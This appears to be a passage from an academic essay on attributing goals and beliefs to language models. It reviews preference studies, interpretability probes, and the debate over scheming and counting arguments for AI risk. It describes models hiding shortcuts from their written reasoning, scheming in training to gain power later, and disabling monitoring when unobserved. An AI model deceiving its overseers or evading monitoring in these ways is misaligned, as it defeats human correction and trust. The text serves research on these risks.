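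Several models also strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. Wang and colleagues corrected their scores for this, but not their count of circular preferences. When they left out the most biased models, the link between capability and consistency weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for professional tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for what they prefer. The values they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and promised that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

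Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Entries written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The result for preferred outcomes contrasts with that for Adams and Dickinson's rats, which pressed the lever less once the food had lost its value to them.

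The models may not have believed the sponsor's promises. This is the problem of two unknowns again, since a model that wants an outcome has no reason to work for it if it thinks the promise is empty. Promises to fund harmful causes did make the entries worse than entries with no sponsor, so the models were not ignoring the promises altogether. But that effect may have been a trained reaction to harmful subjects, so it doesn't settle whether the models believed the promises. Whether or not they did, the fitted values are a poor guide to effort, even if they predict choices well.

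Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a given person would pay for various things and how much that person would pay to exchange one for another. They found that no single scale of value reproduced the answers. This is evidence about the models' beliefs about another person's preferences, and the models' own preferences may be more or less consistent.

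### What models write about their reasons

We often find out what people want by asking them. Yamin and colleagues asked their models how they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The stated weightings matched only 24% to 60% of the models' decisions. Weightings that the researchers had fitted to those same decisions matched 61% to 82%, though the fitting gave them some advantage. But the stated weightings also consistently exaggerated how much a missed illness mattered. The models may have been writing what people would expect a careful doctor to say.

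Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Smith and colleagues considered this reasoning useful evidence, because the most elaborate deception they knew of in 2025 still depended on plans that the models had written down. They doubted that deception would continue to depend on written plans.

A more capable model may be able to plan without writing the plan down. Smith and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model based on its written reasoning may teach it to obscure that reasoning. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. The penalty does not favour giving them up.

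A model could therefore have a tendency to take shortcuts but not to write about them. An instrumentalist who relies on a model's written reasoning should ask whether any part of training rewarded leaving things out. A realist can add that, if so, someone who read only the reasoning might think the model had lost a goal when it had only stopped writing about it.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

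In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers searching inside a model should look for attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that a bridge is closed or wanting it to open. Ideally, they would produce a running log of what a system believes, wants and intends. Most existing methods find concepts instead. They may show that some state is active whenever the text concerns a bridge, but not whether the model believes, hopes or merely imagines something about the bridge. Chalmers allows for attitudes that work only roughly like human beliefs, so the search can start before philosophers agree on whether machines have real beliefs.

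Nobody has such a log, but researchers have recovered pieces of one. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to read an outcome's value from a model's activations. In the larger models, these readings predicted choices almost as well as values fitted to the choices themselves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for beliefs in an open model from OpenAI as it moved around a grid towards a goal. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with about three quarters of the squares right at best. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the recovered map. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with false beliefs about where things were. Some of these matches must be due to chance, though, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to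 any given square.

The attempt to change these beliefs was less successful. Altering the activations in one layer did not change the model's moves, so the researchers had to alter all the layers at once. They had therefore found information about the grid but had not isolated a state that does what Fodor requires of a belief.

When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and most of its wrong moves led towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, it was pursuing something besides the goal in its instructions, and nobody would have noticed this on a grid where the key opened a door.

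A pattern in behavior can be real even if researchers find no inner state that matches it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. Each attack may result separately from the program's search for good moves, so an opponent can learn to expect them even if nothing in the program represents a discovered attack. They think this exact mechanism is unlikely in language models, but deception could similarly result from separate processes. It would then still be real in Dennett's sense, but a detector that looked for a single inner sign of it would fail.

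Linguists and philosophers had a similar argument about grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) replied to 25 commentaries on an earlier article of theirs. They hold that linguists have discovered real patterns, which help to explain both brains and language models, and that a model can have grammatical structure even if its inner states do not match any particular theory of syntax. They still cite experiments that altered models' inner states as especially important evidence of such structure. Commentaries by Raphaël Millière and by Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman had discussed which representations are real, and Futrell and Mahowald want researchers to settle this by studying how the networks work.

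This is a sensible middle position between Dennett's and Fodor's, but it is easier to hold about grammar than about goals. Linguists have spent decades working out what to look for, and they can test a proposed structure on any number of sentences. Nobody has an equally detailed theory of what a language model wants.

### From prediction to risk

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns situations no one has yet observed, in which a system behaves well in training and testing, then does something disastrous once it has the opportunity. The usual explanation is that the system had the wrong goal all along.

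Rohin Shah, whose group had repeated the CoinRun experiment, objects that this explanation doesn't work if having a goal only means being predictable from the intentional stance. People may have been able to use the stance to predict everything the system has done so far, but none of that involved human extinction. To expect such a prediction to hold when it does involve extinction, they need a further reason, such as knowledge of how the system works, a trend in earlier systems, or an account of which solutions training tends to favour. Shah accepts that the intentional stance describes what people mean by agency, but doesn't think it can support the argument for risk.

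One reply is that attributing a goal to a system can include a claim about new conditions. Saying that a system wants power would then mean predicting that it will also seek power in unfamiliar situations. This makes the attribution riskier and more interesting, but the reply's proponents concede that believing it still requires assumptions about the system's workings or training. Shah's objection is hard to escape, and it applies equally to reassuring predictions, since a model that has seemed to want to be helpful in every test has also been observed only in tests.

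In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised an argument for AI risk based on scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed this argument in a report the year before. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could lead a clever system to behave well in training, because doing so would help it survive and pursue the goal later. Far fewer goals would make it value good behaviour for its own sake. So if training selects more or less at random from all the goals that produce good behaviour, the result will probably be a schemer.

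Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Far more networks fit their training examples and fail on new ones than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. They blamed the mistake partly on "goal realism", the idea that a system has a goal over and above its behavioral tendencies, as if it contained a slot that training could fill with anything. They held that a goal is a convenient summary of those tendencies, so there is no separate list of goals to count, and the best guess is that a model will keep behaving much as it did in training. They also thought that goal realism had misled Fodor about natural selection.

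Evan Hubinger, who studies such risks at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. A simple program can be written into a network's weights in more ways than a complicated one, which may be why networks do well on new examples. Counting would then work, but it would require knowing whether scheming is a simple program. Carlsmith's argument was looser than a strict count. He thought that many goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

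Belrose and Pope are right that nobody should assume a model has a "goal slot", a separate part that holds its goals, and the evidence from language models gives little support for one. But their view removes less of the danger than they suggest. The prediction that a network will go on behaving as it did in training fits both a CoinRun network that gets the coin and one that runs to the right-hand end, because in training these were the same behaviour. The network that missed the coin did not need a goal slot to go wrong. A collection of tendencies can also include planning, as in the network that solved Sokoban puzzles, and a model that plans could hide its shortcuts without having one overall goal.

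Rejecting goal realism therefore weakens one argument for expecting schemers, which depends on counting goals as if they were separate from behaviour. It leaves open Shah's question of how a model's tendencies extend to new situations.

### What to test before relying on a goal

An instrumentalist justifies attributing a goal to a model only by how well the attribution predicts the model's behavior, so it should be tested in the conditions where people will rely on it. If a company wants to use "this model wants to help customers" to decide what access to give it, the test cases should include that access, real opportunities to take shortcuts, and customers whose interests conflict with the company's. The attribution should also predict better than a short description without goals, such as "it gives the kind of answer that raters liked". Simple precautions include varying the order and wording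 of the options and allowing the model to express no preference.

For a mild realist, the same goal should show up in kinds of behaviour that have little else in common. A model that really prefers one outcome might be expected to choose it, work harder for it, look for another route when the first is blocked, and keep doing so after someone tells it to stop role-playing. Zhou and Ackerman's models did the first but not the second. Another test is to change what the model believes and see whether its apparent desire stays the same. In the medical decisions, it did not. Two accounts may still do equally well, as Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella did. If they predict the same behaviour in every case that matters, a mild realist can use either one. But if only one predicts that the model will disable its monitoring when nobody is watching, it would be reckless to treat the choice between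 them as a matter of taste.

A strong realist has to find a state inside the model, establish what it represents without relying only on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and change it. Changing a desire should redirect the model in many tasks without altering how it represents the world, whereas changing a belief should alter that representation but not what the model pursues. Researchers have done parts of this in small networks that play games. If researchers did it in a language model, they would have one of the reasons Shah asked for, because a known cause gives better grounds for predicting behaviour in new conditions than past success does. They would still have to check that the state is active in those conditions, since a model that adopts a new character in response to a sentence may also adopt new goals.
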